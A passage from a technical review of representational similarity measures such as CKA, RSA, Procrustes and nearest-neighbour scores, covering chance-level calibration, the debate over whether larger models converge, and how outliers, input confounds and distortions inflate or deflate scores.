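1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. Centre each matrix with a formula that allows for the missing diagonal. An entry aᵢⱼ off the diagonal becomes aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of all entries. The diagonal stays at zero.
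3. Take the cosine between the two matrices, as in ordinary CKA.

Debiased CKA can be negative, and its average over all shuffles is exactly zero. For the four pictures it is −0.40, which fits the negative RSA score better than the ordinary CKA of 0.22 does. But four inputs are too few to conclude anything, because the standard deviation of debiased CKA over all shuffles of n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024.

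The correction can change a study's conclusions. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people who looked at 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was positive for every layer and every brain area, but it was almost as high after they shuffled the scans. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for some brain areas when the scans were in their true order. Only the debiased version reproduced an earlier finding that the first stages of the visual system resemble a network's early layers and later stages resemble its later layers.

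Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that it corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of features. If a study records only Q of a much larger population of neurons, and the population has an effective dimension D, the expected score is roughly the true one multiplied by

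1 / √((1 + (D_A − 1)/Q_A) · (1 + (D_B − 1)/Q_B))

With D = 300 and Q = 200 on both sides, two populations that match perfectly would score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that also leaves out the products of a feature with itself. The problem mostly affects brain recordings, because researchers can read out every feature of an AI model's layer. It would also affect AI models if researchers sampled features to save computation.

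Gröger and colleagues found in simulations that the chance level of Procrustes similarity also rises with width. There is no comparable formula for that level, so anyone who uses the score has to estimate it by shuffling.

### Searching many pairs of layers

Taking the highest score among all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, raises the chance level further. Part of the increase is luck, because each pair of layers gets a slightly different score from a given shuffle. Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs of layers, the expected maximum is at most

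μ + 3σ√(ln M)

where μ is the chance level of a single pair and σ measures how much its scores vary between shuffles. The bound holds even if the layers are not independent. It grows slowly with M, but it does mean that deeper models can reach a higher maximum without being any more alike.

Luck adds little to the neighbour score. If all 1,024 inputs contributed independently, the shuffled scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. The highest of 768 independent scores would then be about 0.013, three standard deviations above the average of 0.0098. Using 0.013 as the chance level lowers the corrected score from 0.152 to 0.149.

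With CKA, searching across layers also raises the chance level because that level differs from layer to layer. The maximum over shuffled scores tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension. Shi and colleagues measured both effects on 136 pairs of real models and found that luck added only 0.00006 to the chance level of the highest-scoring pair of layers. Nearly all the increase came from differences in effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues had demonstrated the effect of depth on artificial models with up to 128 layers of independent noise, where luck can raise the maximum most. The layers of a real model resemble one another, so searching them amounts to far fewer than M independent attempts.

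### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues proposed a procedure that handles all of these effects for any score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum. Call it T.
2. Draw one random reordering of the n inputs and apply it to all layers of model B.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, with a new reordering each time. They recommend at least 200 repetitions.
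5. Put T and the R shuffled maxima in order from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position 0.95 × (R + 1), rounded up. With R = 200, it is the 191st of 201 values.
6. The calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.
7. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled maxima that are at least T)/(R + 1).

Step 2 applies the same reordering to every layer because a model's layers are related. Reordering each layer separately would break that relation and make the search look like more independent attempts than it is.

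Step 3 recomputes the maximum because the study reports a maximum, and the chance level has to be for the same quantity. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result is not enough. By definition, about 5 percent of unrelated pairs exceed their own thresholds. With 768 pairs, that is about 38, and the highest result would come from one of them. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated scores this way in simulations, the scores still rose with the number of layers.

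The calibrated score is a little stricter than the simple correction because it subtracts a high quantile of the shuffled scores instead of their average. For unrelated models, the simple correction gives zero on average, while the calibrated score gives zero at least 95 percent of the time. Calibration takes little computing time for CKA and the neighbour score, because a shuffle only reorders tables the program has already built.

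The procedure assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. This assumption fails if the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, and the shuffles then have to preserve the grouping.

### What happened to the trends

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with calibrated scores. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each score, they calculated how strongly it correlated with the language model's performance rank.

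| Score | Pairs of models | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The rows with 48 pairs cover only DINOv2 models because shuffling takes much longer for Procrustes. On those pairs, Procrustes and CKA behaved similarly.

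The neighbour trend remained after calibration because its chance level is the same for all models, so calibration lowers every score by about the same small amount. For CKA, the chance level rises with model size, so calibration lowers the scores of larger models more. Gröger and colleagues found the same difference between the two measures when they compared video models with language models. They base their claim that models converge only on local neighbourhoods on this difference.

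On its own, the result for linear CKA shows a trend that has weakened but not vanished, with the correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45. The result for debiased CKA is more striking and harder to understand. That score already has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should have very little left to subtract.

### The reply of Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues objected that calibrating a layer maximum can itself remove or reverse a trend. The threshold τ lies close to the highest chance level among all pairs of layers. If this level rises faster than the score as models get larger, the calibrated score falls even though the raw score rises.

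They tested this on four families of language models, each paired with the same 17 vision models. The size trend in the table is the rank correlation between the score and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models. It is 1 if the score rises with every step in size and −1 if it falls with every step.

| Family | Number of sizes | CKA, layer maximum, raw | CKA, layer maximum, calibrated | CKA, middle layer, calibrated | CKA, last layer, calibrated |
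|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend of the layer maximum in three of the four families. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four.

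BLOOMZ supports their objection most strongly. From the smallest to the largest model, the average maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold from 0.135 to 0.184, so the difference between them stayed at 0.20. But the highest chance levels were usually in the first two layers of the language model, while the best matches were mostly near the end. When Shi and colleagues subtracted only the threshold of the pair of layers that produced the maximum, the trend was 0.76.

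Whether that is fairer depends on the question. Testing whether the best match between two models could be due to chance requires a threshold that covers the whole search, as in the procedure of Gröger and colleagues. But if the question is whether the match improves with model size, it is odd to subtract a number from layers where the match did not occur.

The objection is weaker for LLaMA-1, where the highest chance levels were in the late layers, close to the best matches. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the chance threshold rose by 0.033 and the maximum raw CKA by only 0.014, which is the problem Gröger and colleagues warned about. Subtracting the threshold of the best-matching pair alone still gave a trend of −0.91.

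In the Pythia family, the raw score rose by about 0.024 with each doubling of the model's size, while the threshold rose by 0.006, and the trend survived calibration. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.03. Their account of the mechanism was more accurate. Using the raw scores and thresholds forecast from each model's effective dimension, they predicted which of two Pythia models would score higher after calibration. They made this prediction for 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 were correct.

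Debiased CKA needs almost no calibration, so it offers a check on both sides. With calibration, its layer-maximum trend rose from 0.83 to 0.84 for BLOOMZ and from 0.38 to 0.44 for OpenLLaMA, and stayed at 0.90 for Pythia and −0.38 for LLaMA-1. Three of the four trends are positive, but only those for BLOOMZ and Pythia are strong.

Three model sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results therefore can't establish a trend in either direction on their own. The positive trends at fixed layers also depend on how the researchers prepared the vectors, and one of them reverses under another common method of preparation.

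The two groups also report different measurements. When Shi and colleagues pooled their 187 pairs of models, as Gröger and colleagues had done, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the rank of the language model only from 0.50 to 0.40, while the correlation for neighbours stayed at 0.51. Some of the difference may arise because Shi and colleagues did not include the largest LLaMA model. For debiased CKA, they found a change from 0.37 to 0.36, where Gröger and colleagues had found a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. The smaller change is more plausible in theory, because the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001, which makes the threshold too small to reorder models whose scores differ by more than that.

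Both groups agree that the neighbour trend survives calibration. A rise in the maximum CKA across layers is poor evidence of convergence because chance agreement rises too, but a flat maximum after calibration is also poor evidence against it. Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance avoids both problems. In Shi and colleagues' data, it rises with model size in all four families, though weakly in OpenLLaMA.

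### Significant scores and untrained networks

All 204 pairs of models in the study by Gröger and colleagues scored significantly above chance on both CKA and the neighbour-based measure. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. The CKA scores were significant even though their trend largely disappeared, so significance doesn't distinguish the two measures.

A significant result means only that the true pairing of the inputs affects the score, and the agreement may still be small. With 1,024 inputs, a debiased CKA of 0.005 would be more than three standard deviations above chance, yet the two representations would be almost entirely different. The test also does not show what the models have in common. Two models that both separated indoor scenes from outdoor scenes and shared nothing else would pass it easily.

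The test also can't show that the models learned what they share. Suppose two image models have random weights and no training. Two nearly identical photographs will still produce nearly identical vectors in each model, so the models will agree on some neighbours. Shuffling removes this agreement too, so the calibrated score counts it as similarity between the models.

For this reason, a second baseline is the score between two untrained networks with the same architectures as the trained models but random weights. The inputs, layers and settings stay the same. If the untrained networks shared 5 percent of their neighbours and the trained ones 16 percent, training would account for at most 11 percentage points. This baseline matters most when two models with different objectives receive the same images or the same text. A picture and its caption have less in common on the surface, so untrained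 vision and language models should score lower, although captions with the same words may go with pictures of similar colours.

Gröger and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by feeding the same random numbers to two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with the number of features, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Random numbers contain no near-duplicates or categories, so the result is weak evidence about how untrained networks would score on real photographs or sentences.

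## High scores that conceal differences

Correcting for chance removes the agreement that two unrelated models would show, but a few inputs or features on which the models really do agree can still produce almost the whole score. As an extreme example, we could add a picture of a jellyfish to the four pictures of cats and cars and suppose that both models place it at 1000.

| Score | Cats and cars | With the jellyfish |
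|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.22 | 0.99998 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.47 | 0.99999 |
| RSA, Pearson | −0.29 | 0.99999 |
| RSA, Spearman | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The models differ on the cats and cars exactly as much as before. But the gap between the jellyfish and the other pictures now accounts for 796,005 of each model's total sum of squares of 796,022, and the arrangement of the cats and cars for only 17. Spearman RSA rises less because it uses ranks, but it still rises because the four distances involving the jellyfish, out of ten, are the largest in both models. The neighbour score hardly changes because the jellyfish is not the nearest neighbour of any other picture. The nearest neighbours match only for the jellyfish, whose nearest neighbour is the white car in both models, so the score is 0.20, below the chance level of 0.25.

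With five inputs, one shuffle in five pairs the jellyfish with itself, so a CKA near 1 would not be significant. With 1,024 inputs and one such outlier, only one shuffle in 1,024 would pair the outlier with itself, and the calibrated CKA would stay close to 1. Debiased CKA is less affected by a single outlier because it leaves out each input's product with itself, and for these five inputs it is 0.47. But if both models also place a sixth picture at 1000, the product of the two outliers raises the score in the same way, and debiased CKA exceeds 0.999.

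### A few inputs can determine the score

Real representations have many directions of variation, and CKA weights each by the square of its variance. The formula appears in the work of Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of model A along its i-th principal direction, and uᵢ lists the positions of all inputs along that direction, scaled to length 1. The same quantities for model B are μⱼ and vⱼ.

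Suppose two models each have one direction that carries half of the variance and fifty others that carry 1 percent each. The models share the large direction, but their small directions are unrelated. CKA is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) = 0.98, even though half of the variance in each model has no counterpart in the other. Procrustes similarity is only 0.50.

Nguyen and colleagues reported in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) that very deep or wide image classifiers contained long blocks of consecutive layers with very high CKA, and that within a block a single direction carried most of the variance. To explain this odd result, they later measured where each test image lay along that direction. Most images lay close together, but a small group had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in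 ten categories, these images had blue backgrounds. In a second network that differed only in its random seed, they had white backgrounds.

The researchers then removed the 10 percent of images with the largest values and recomputed CKA. The blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1 percent was enough. They had used a debiased form of CKA throughout, so debiasing doesn't solve the problem when several outliers point in the same direction.

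Outliers raise the score only if both representations have them. Because the dominant images differed between random seeds, the blocks of one network had little similarity to those of another. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how low CKA can go in such cases. They take a centred representation, leave a share ρ of the inputs in place and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered version approaches

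ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D

where m is the mean vector of the inputs that stayed in place, s is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and D is the effective dimension. If only one input moves, and it started at a typical distance from the centre, this simplifies to √D/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, the limit is 0.01/10, or 0.001, although 9,999 inputs have not moved at all.

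Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and shifted the representations of one category of images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted representations dropped to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 percent accuracy.

They also took a trained network and trained it further to keep its original outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards values they had chosen.

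| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| High CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High CKA between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low CKA between all layers | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the chart of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot while keeping accuracy above 85 percent. In the network with high CKA between all layers, part of a single category had moved far away from everything else. The training process was not designed to cause this shift.

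These experiments show that CKA can change greatly while a network's accuracy barely changes. They don't show how often this happens without deliberate editing, and the edited scores compare layers within a single network rather than two models. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such shifts, but they advise particular caution with downloaded models whose training the researcher did not control. Studies of convergence mostly use such models.

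### What CKA misses in the smaller directions

If a few large directions determine CKA, two representations can differ in all the others without changing the score much. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation can be removed before a score changes detectably. They took the last layer of BERT, deleted its principal directions one by one, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. At each stage, they also trained a simple classifier on the remaining directions to tell positive from negative film reviews.

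| Score | Directions deleted before the score reacts | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier was 80 percent accurate with all directions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. PWCCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two representations that correlate best, regardless of how much variance they carry.

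BERT has 768 features per layer, so only about 23 directions were left when CKA detected the removal. Most of the sentiment information that the classifier could use had already been lost. By this standard, two models could share about two dozen directions, differ in more than 700, and still look as similar as two training runs of the same model.

The thresholds depend on how much each score varies between random seeds, so they reflect seed noise as well as sensitivity. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a second test on ten BERT models with varying numbers of deleted directions. The rank correlation between each score and the loss in the classifier's accuracy was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. CKA is still the weakest of the three, but by a smaller margin than the first test suggests.

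### Outlier features in language models

In many language models, a few features have values far larger than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and calculated how much each feature contributed. In one late layer of XLNet, a single feature out of 768 accounted for more than 99 percent of the average similarity.

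CKA subtracts the mean of every feature, so a feature with a large but constant value would do little harm. But some of these features also vary a lot from token to token. When the researchers deleted one feature from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new similarities between tokens explained only 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. When they deleted three features from the last layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained 23 percent. Changes this large would probably alter many tokens' nearest neighbours too, so counting neighbours doesn't reliably protect against outlier features.

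The features that dominate similarity scores matter much less for what the models do. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting these features to zero hardly changed the predicted words. In BERT, the mismatch between their effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller. The features responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every feature to the same variance, the similarities between words agreed better with human judgements in almost all layers.

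All four models had outlier features despite their different training objectives, which included next-token prediction for GPT-2 and masked prediction for BERT. Two such models might therefore get a high similarity score partly because both respond strongly to full stops. Timkey and van Schijndel compared tokens within one model and did not compute CKA between models, so the size of this effect is unknown. Averaging over all the tokens of a caption and clipping extreme values, as Huh and colleagues did, should reduce it.

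### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two models can also get a high similarity score because the inputs resemble each other, which is why even untrained networks share some neighbours. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared two pairs of image networks using 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. The first pair was an ImageNet classifier and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. The second pair was made by adding so much random noise to the ImageNet classifier's weights that the resulting networks were effectively random. At the first layer, CKA was 0.95 for the trained pair and 0.99 for the random pair.

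Their correction works on the tables of similarities:

1. Compute a table K₀ of the similarities between the inputs themselves, for example from the pixel values.
2. For each model, find the number α for which αK₀ comes closest to the model's own table K, and subtract it: K′ = K − αK₀.
3. Remove the negative eigenvalues from K′, because CKA requires a table that could consist of inner products.
4. Compute CKA from the two corrected tables.

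After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43). Twenty images is a very small sample, and chance agreement probably contributes to all four scores, so their order is more informative than their values.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 was more similar to the ImageNet classifier than random networks were to one another. At the fourth of eight stages, the corrected score identified all 50 as more similar. Ordinary CKA identified either none or 14, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth stage on, neither version identified more than 2. The correction assumes that input similarity adds to whatever else the model represents, which is less plausible in deep layers.

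Davari and colleagues found the same problem without adding noise to the weights. They compared a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10, one that had memorised random labels for the same images, and one that was untrained. The early layers had high CKA, although their filters (the small patterns a layer responds to) looked completely different. Inherited similarity may also help explain why Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that CKA between image classifiers approaches 1 as the networks get wider, starting with the early layers.

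Text has a similar problem. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, gave language models the captions of photographs and used RSA to compare the models with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the photographs. The models already agreed with the scans at the first layer, and agreement rose over later layers before levelling off. The first-layer score almost perfectly predicted where a model's agreement would level off (correlation 0.97), and even the representation from the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, predicted it fairly well (0.78). These results suggest that much of the agreement comes from coarse content, such as which concepts a caption mentions, and less from how the sentence combines them. The rise after the first layer suggests that the model's processing also contributes.

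### Confounds in the stimuli

Suppose one system represents the shininess of objects and another represents their shape. If the shiny objects in the test set also happen to have similar shapes, the two systems will arrange the objects in much the same way, and RSA will be high. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built an extreme case of this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one network normally on CIFAR-10. For a second network, they added a single pixel to every image, at a location that indicated the image's category. They chose the ten locations so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network.

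The second network learned to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly when they contained the pixel and did little better than guessing when they didn't. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the researchers chose pixel locations whose distances did not match those in the first network.

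They then repeated the experiment with brain recordings in place of the first network. Networks that relied on a small white patch resembled recordings from monkeys' visual cortex as closely as normal networks did. For the comparison with human brain scans, the researchers could place the patches by hand without using the brain data. They followed the obvious hierarchy of the categories, with animate things on one side, inanimate things on the other, and faces near faces. This was enough to match a normal network's score. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* returns to this argument and contrasts the high RSA scores of image networks with their failure to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

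This problem could also affect comparisons between AI models. The comparison between the two CIFAR-10 networks used only 50 images, the five most typical of each category, so a match at the level of the ten categories could produce most of the score. RSA did detect the planted shortcuts in the image models of Klabunde and colleagues, so a shortcut doesn't necessarily go undetected unless it reproduces the distances between categories. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published result. But the hierarchy experiment makes them a realistic possibility, because colour, texture and shape all tend to differ more between an animal and a vehicle than between two animals.

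Some researchers would reply that a representation is a set of relations between inputs, so two systems with the same relations have the same representation, whatever features they use. On that view, the high score was correct, but only for images with the pixel. The same two networks had a low score on ordinary images, so anyone who takes this view still has to specify the inputs for which the representations are the same.

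In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an additional objective that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. The specialised networks scored about as high on similarity to the normal networks as other normal networks did (RSA was 0.961 and 0.958 respectively, and CKA was 0.976 for both). Both measures ignore rotations by design, so they could hardly be expected to detect how the work is divided among neurons. But the two groups also behaved somewhat differently on heavily blurred digits, where the normal networks were right 31.8 percent of the time and the specialised ones 28.2 percent.

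### Are the dominant directions the important ones?

The best defence of CKA is that the large directions may be large because they matter. This would explain why CKA matches corresponding layers across random seeds so well, as Kornblith and colleagues found and Ding and colleagues confirmed for BERT. PWCCA scored the seventh layers of two training runs as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA scored the seventh layer of another run as a closer match than the fourth or tenth layer of the same run. A score that gives heavy weight to every small direction also picks up a lot of noise.

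The backgrounds of the dominant images in the work of Nguyen and colleagues are a real property of the photographs, and networks that respond to those backgrounds have learned something about the data.

However, a direction with high variance doesn't necessarily have much effect on the model's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty whenever the largest direction carried more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not drop. The outlier features in GPT-2 and XLNet were also large but had little influence on the predictions. Researchers can test a direction's importance by deleting it and checking whether the model's outputs change.

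Two models can share important directions without sharing the rest of their representations. If a CKA of 0.9 comes from three directions that both models rely on, it is good evidence that they share those three but little evidence that they share the hundreds of others.

### Checks for inflation

Most of these problems are easy to test for once the representations are available. The checks that need no extra data are a sensible place to start. Any check that changes the number of inputs or the effective dimension also changes the chance level, which then has to be recomputed.

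1. Inspect the spectrum. For each layer, calculate the share of variance in every principal direction, along with the effective dimension. In the example with one large and fifty small directions, the effective dimension is only 3.9, which is a warning that very few directions determine CKA.
2. Drop the dominant directions, then the dominant inputs. Removing the large direction in that example lowers CKA from 0.98 to the chance level, which is about 0.05 with 1,024 inputs. For inputs, remove the 1 percent that lie furthest along the largest direction of either model, then 10 percent, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Without the jellyfish, CKA returns from 0.99998 to 0.22.
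3. Clip extreme values or rescale every feature to the same variance. Both make the score depend on the choice of axes, so it's best to report it with and without them.
4. Control for input similarity. Compare the score with the untrained-network baseline, and subtract the similarity of the inputs as Cui and colleagues did. For captions, a table of shared words could take the place of pixel similarity. When one model receives pictures and the other captions, each needs its own table.
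5. Compare within categories. Compute the score separately for animals, vehicles and so on, or shuffle the inputs only within their categories. The average score over these restricted shuffles is what agreement on the categories alone would produce.

The last check can make the biggest difference. Suppose two models divide a large set of inputs into the same two equal groups, and in both models every distance between the groups is larger than every distance within them. About half of all pairs then have one input from each group, and Spearman RSA is 0.75 even if the models agree on nothing else.

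The neighbour score is harder to inflate, but broad categories raise it too. If two models sort 1,024 inputs into the same 16 equal categories and are otherwise unrelated, each input's ten nearest neighbours in each model are a random choice from the 63 others in its category, so the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16. Shuffling all the inputs would give a chance level of 0.01, so 0.16 would look like strong evidence of a shared representation. This example shows that broad categories alone could produce a score the size of the one Huh and colleagues found, but it does not explain their score, because the Wikipedia pictures they used do not fall into 16 equal categories.

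## Low scores that conceal agreement

Two models can also agree much more than their score indicates. Suppose four inputs sit at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in another. The six distances between the inputs have the same order in both models, so every input has the same neighbours in both.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours, any k | 1 |
| RSA, Spearman | 1 |
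| Procrustes similarity | 0.93 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.88 |
| CKA | 0.86 |

The second model's distances are a monotone distortion of the first model's, meaning that a single increasing function turns each distance in the first model into the matching distance in the second. Here the function keeps 1, 2 and 3 unchanged and turns 4, 6 and 7 into 97, 99 and 100. Moving the last input further away would lower CKA only to 0.84. With more inputs and more directions, CKA can fall much further, as it did with the exponential distortion described earlier.

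Real models may differ by a distortion and by genuine disagreement at the same time. Shi and colleagues worked out how the two combine. If the second model's distances are a monotone distortion of the first model's plus independent random errors, then for many inputs

CKA ≈ c / √(1 + σ²/v²)

where c is the CKA that the distortion alone would give, σ is the typical size of the errors and v is the overall spread of the distorted distances. With c = 0.86 and errors half as large as the spread, CKA is about 0.77. The neighbour score doesn't depend on c at all. It falls only when errors carry inputs across the boundary between an input's k nearest neighbours and the rest. A low CKA with a high neighbour score therefore suggests distortion, while a low neighbour score needs another explanation.

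### When two objectives learn the same relation

The proof by Shi and colleagues that training objectives can cause such distortions uses a model with a finite set of inputs and a fixed table K of similarities between them, with ones on the diagonal. Each training example pairs an input x with a partner x′, and more similar inputs appear together more often, in proportion to exp(K(x, x′)/t). The number t, called the temperature, sets how strongly similarity affects the pairing. Two learners then train on such examples with different contrastive objectives:

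1. For each pair of inputs, let R be the number of times they appear together divided by the number expected by chance. In this model, R = exp(K/t)/Z, where Z is a constant.
2. InfoNCE, the type of objective behind CLIP, rewards a model for picking the true partner out of a list of candidates. Its best solution depends on the logarithm of R, so it recovers K itself.
3. The spectral contrastive objective uses squared errors, and its best solution has inner products equal to R. Once the vectors are scaled to length 1, the inner products are exp((K − 1)/t).

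The InfoNCE learner therefore learns the logarithm of what the spectral learner learns, apart from constants. If D is the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner, the spectral learner's squared distance is 2(1 − exp(−D/(2t))). At a temperature of 0.3, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.31, 1.62 and 1.93. The order stays the same, but the larger distances end up closer together.

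As the training data grow, the probability that the two learners agree on the order of all distances approaches 1, provided no two distances are equal. But their CKA approaches a limit below 1. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE does not lower CKA in this model, because it shrinks all squared distances by the same factor.

Shi and colleagues checked the theorem with 256 inputs arranged in clusters. They computed the best solution for each set of training examples directly, without a neural network, and compared 96 pairs of learners at each of eight sample sizes. They counted two learners as agreeing on order if all 28 distances among eight chosen inputs came in exactly the same order for both.

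| Training examples | Pairs with the same order |
|---|---|
| Up to 2²⁸ (about 270 million) | 0 of 96 |
| 2³¹ (about 2 billion) | 7 of 96 |
| 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) | 94 of 96 |
| 2³⁷ and 2⁴⁰ | 96 of 96 |

Before the runs, they had predicted that 90 percent of pairs would agree at about 2³³·⁷⁵ examples. The two learners' geometries never matched. After each learner's distances were divided by their mean, the largest difference between the two learners settled at a median of 0.348, the value the theorem gives, and CKA settled at 0.86. Undoing the distortion reduced the difference to 0.0006, about the same as the difference between two runs with the same objective.

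The number of examples runs into the billions because requiring an identical order is so strict. With only about a million examples, models trained with the two different objectives already shared 76 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. Two InfoNCE runs shared 81 percent and two spectral runs shared 74 percent, so changing the objective made no visible difference to the neighbour score.

Neural networks behaved differently. Shi and colleagues trained some image networks with InfoNCE and others with the spectral objective on CIFAR-5m, a collection of millions of small pictures, and compared them on 2,048 new pictures. After training on 500,000 images, two InfoNCE networks shared 72 percent of their ten nearest neighbours and two spectral networks shared 64 percent, but networks with different objectives shared only 31 percent. The best-fitting monotone function removed a median of 15 percent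 of the difference in distances that remained after a straight-line fit. As a check, the researchers applied the theorem's distortion to a network, and the same method removed all of the remaining difference.

The distortion predicted by the theorem would have spread the spectral representation over more than 300 effective dimensions, but the trained spectral networks differed in the opposite direction, with about 12 effective dimensions compared with 68 for InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.2. InfoNCE networks trained at two different temperatures also produced different neighbours, although changing the temperature is only a rescaling in the theory.

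These networks did not meet the theorem's conditions. Their vectors had 128 numbers, far too few to represent an arbitrary table of similarities between so many images, and the spectral objective was unstable unless the researchers limited the length of the vectors. The theorem still holds, but it describes a possible result of training with different objectives. That result did not occur in the only trained networks used to test it, where the low scores mostly reflected real disagreement.

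### Two runs of the same objective

Scores can also be low when the objective is identical. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x into a representation Ex and reconstructs the input as WEx, where E and W are matrices. If V is any invertible matrix, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ changes the representation but leaves every output the same. The reconstruction error therefore can't determine how much the representation stretches each direction.

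The starting weights determine it instead. When training proceeds in very small steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value throughout. If λ is one of its eigenvalues, training ends with squared distances along a corresponding direction multiplied by

(λ + √(λ² + 4)) / 2

An eigenvalue of 1.5 doubles the squared distances and an eigenvalue of −1.5 halves them. Two runs with different random starting weights scale these distances by different factors, so their CKA is below 1 no matter how much data is used in training.

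In the experiment, the model compressed 16 numbers into four. Without any added constraint, no pair of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 or a neighbour score of 0.95. This was true of all 48 pairs at each sample size and of 500 pairs trained with the equivalent of unlimited data. With 65,536 examples and fairly large training steps, CKA averaged about 0.85 and the neighbour score averaged 0.72.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the freedom because only one set of factors minimises the penalised error. With weight decay, at least 47 of 48 pairs met both thresholds given 4,096 or more examples. Starting from very small weights or forcing W to equal Eᵀ also worked.

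This distortion stretches some directions more than others, so it is not monotone and can change which inputs are neighbours. A low neighbour score therefore does not rule it out. However, both runs represent the same four-dimensional part of the input, so linear regression can recover either representation almost perfectly from the other. A CKA of 0.85 between models trained with different objectives would not be evidence that the objective matters if two runs of one objective also reached only 0.85.

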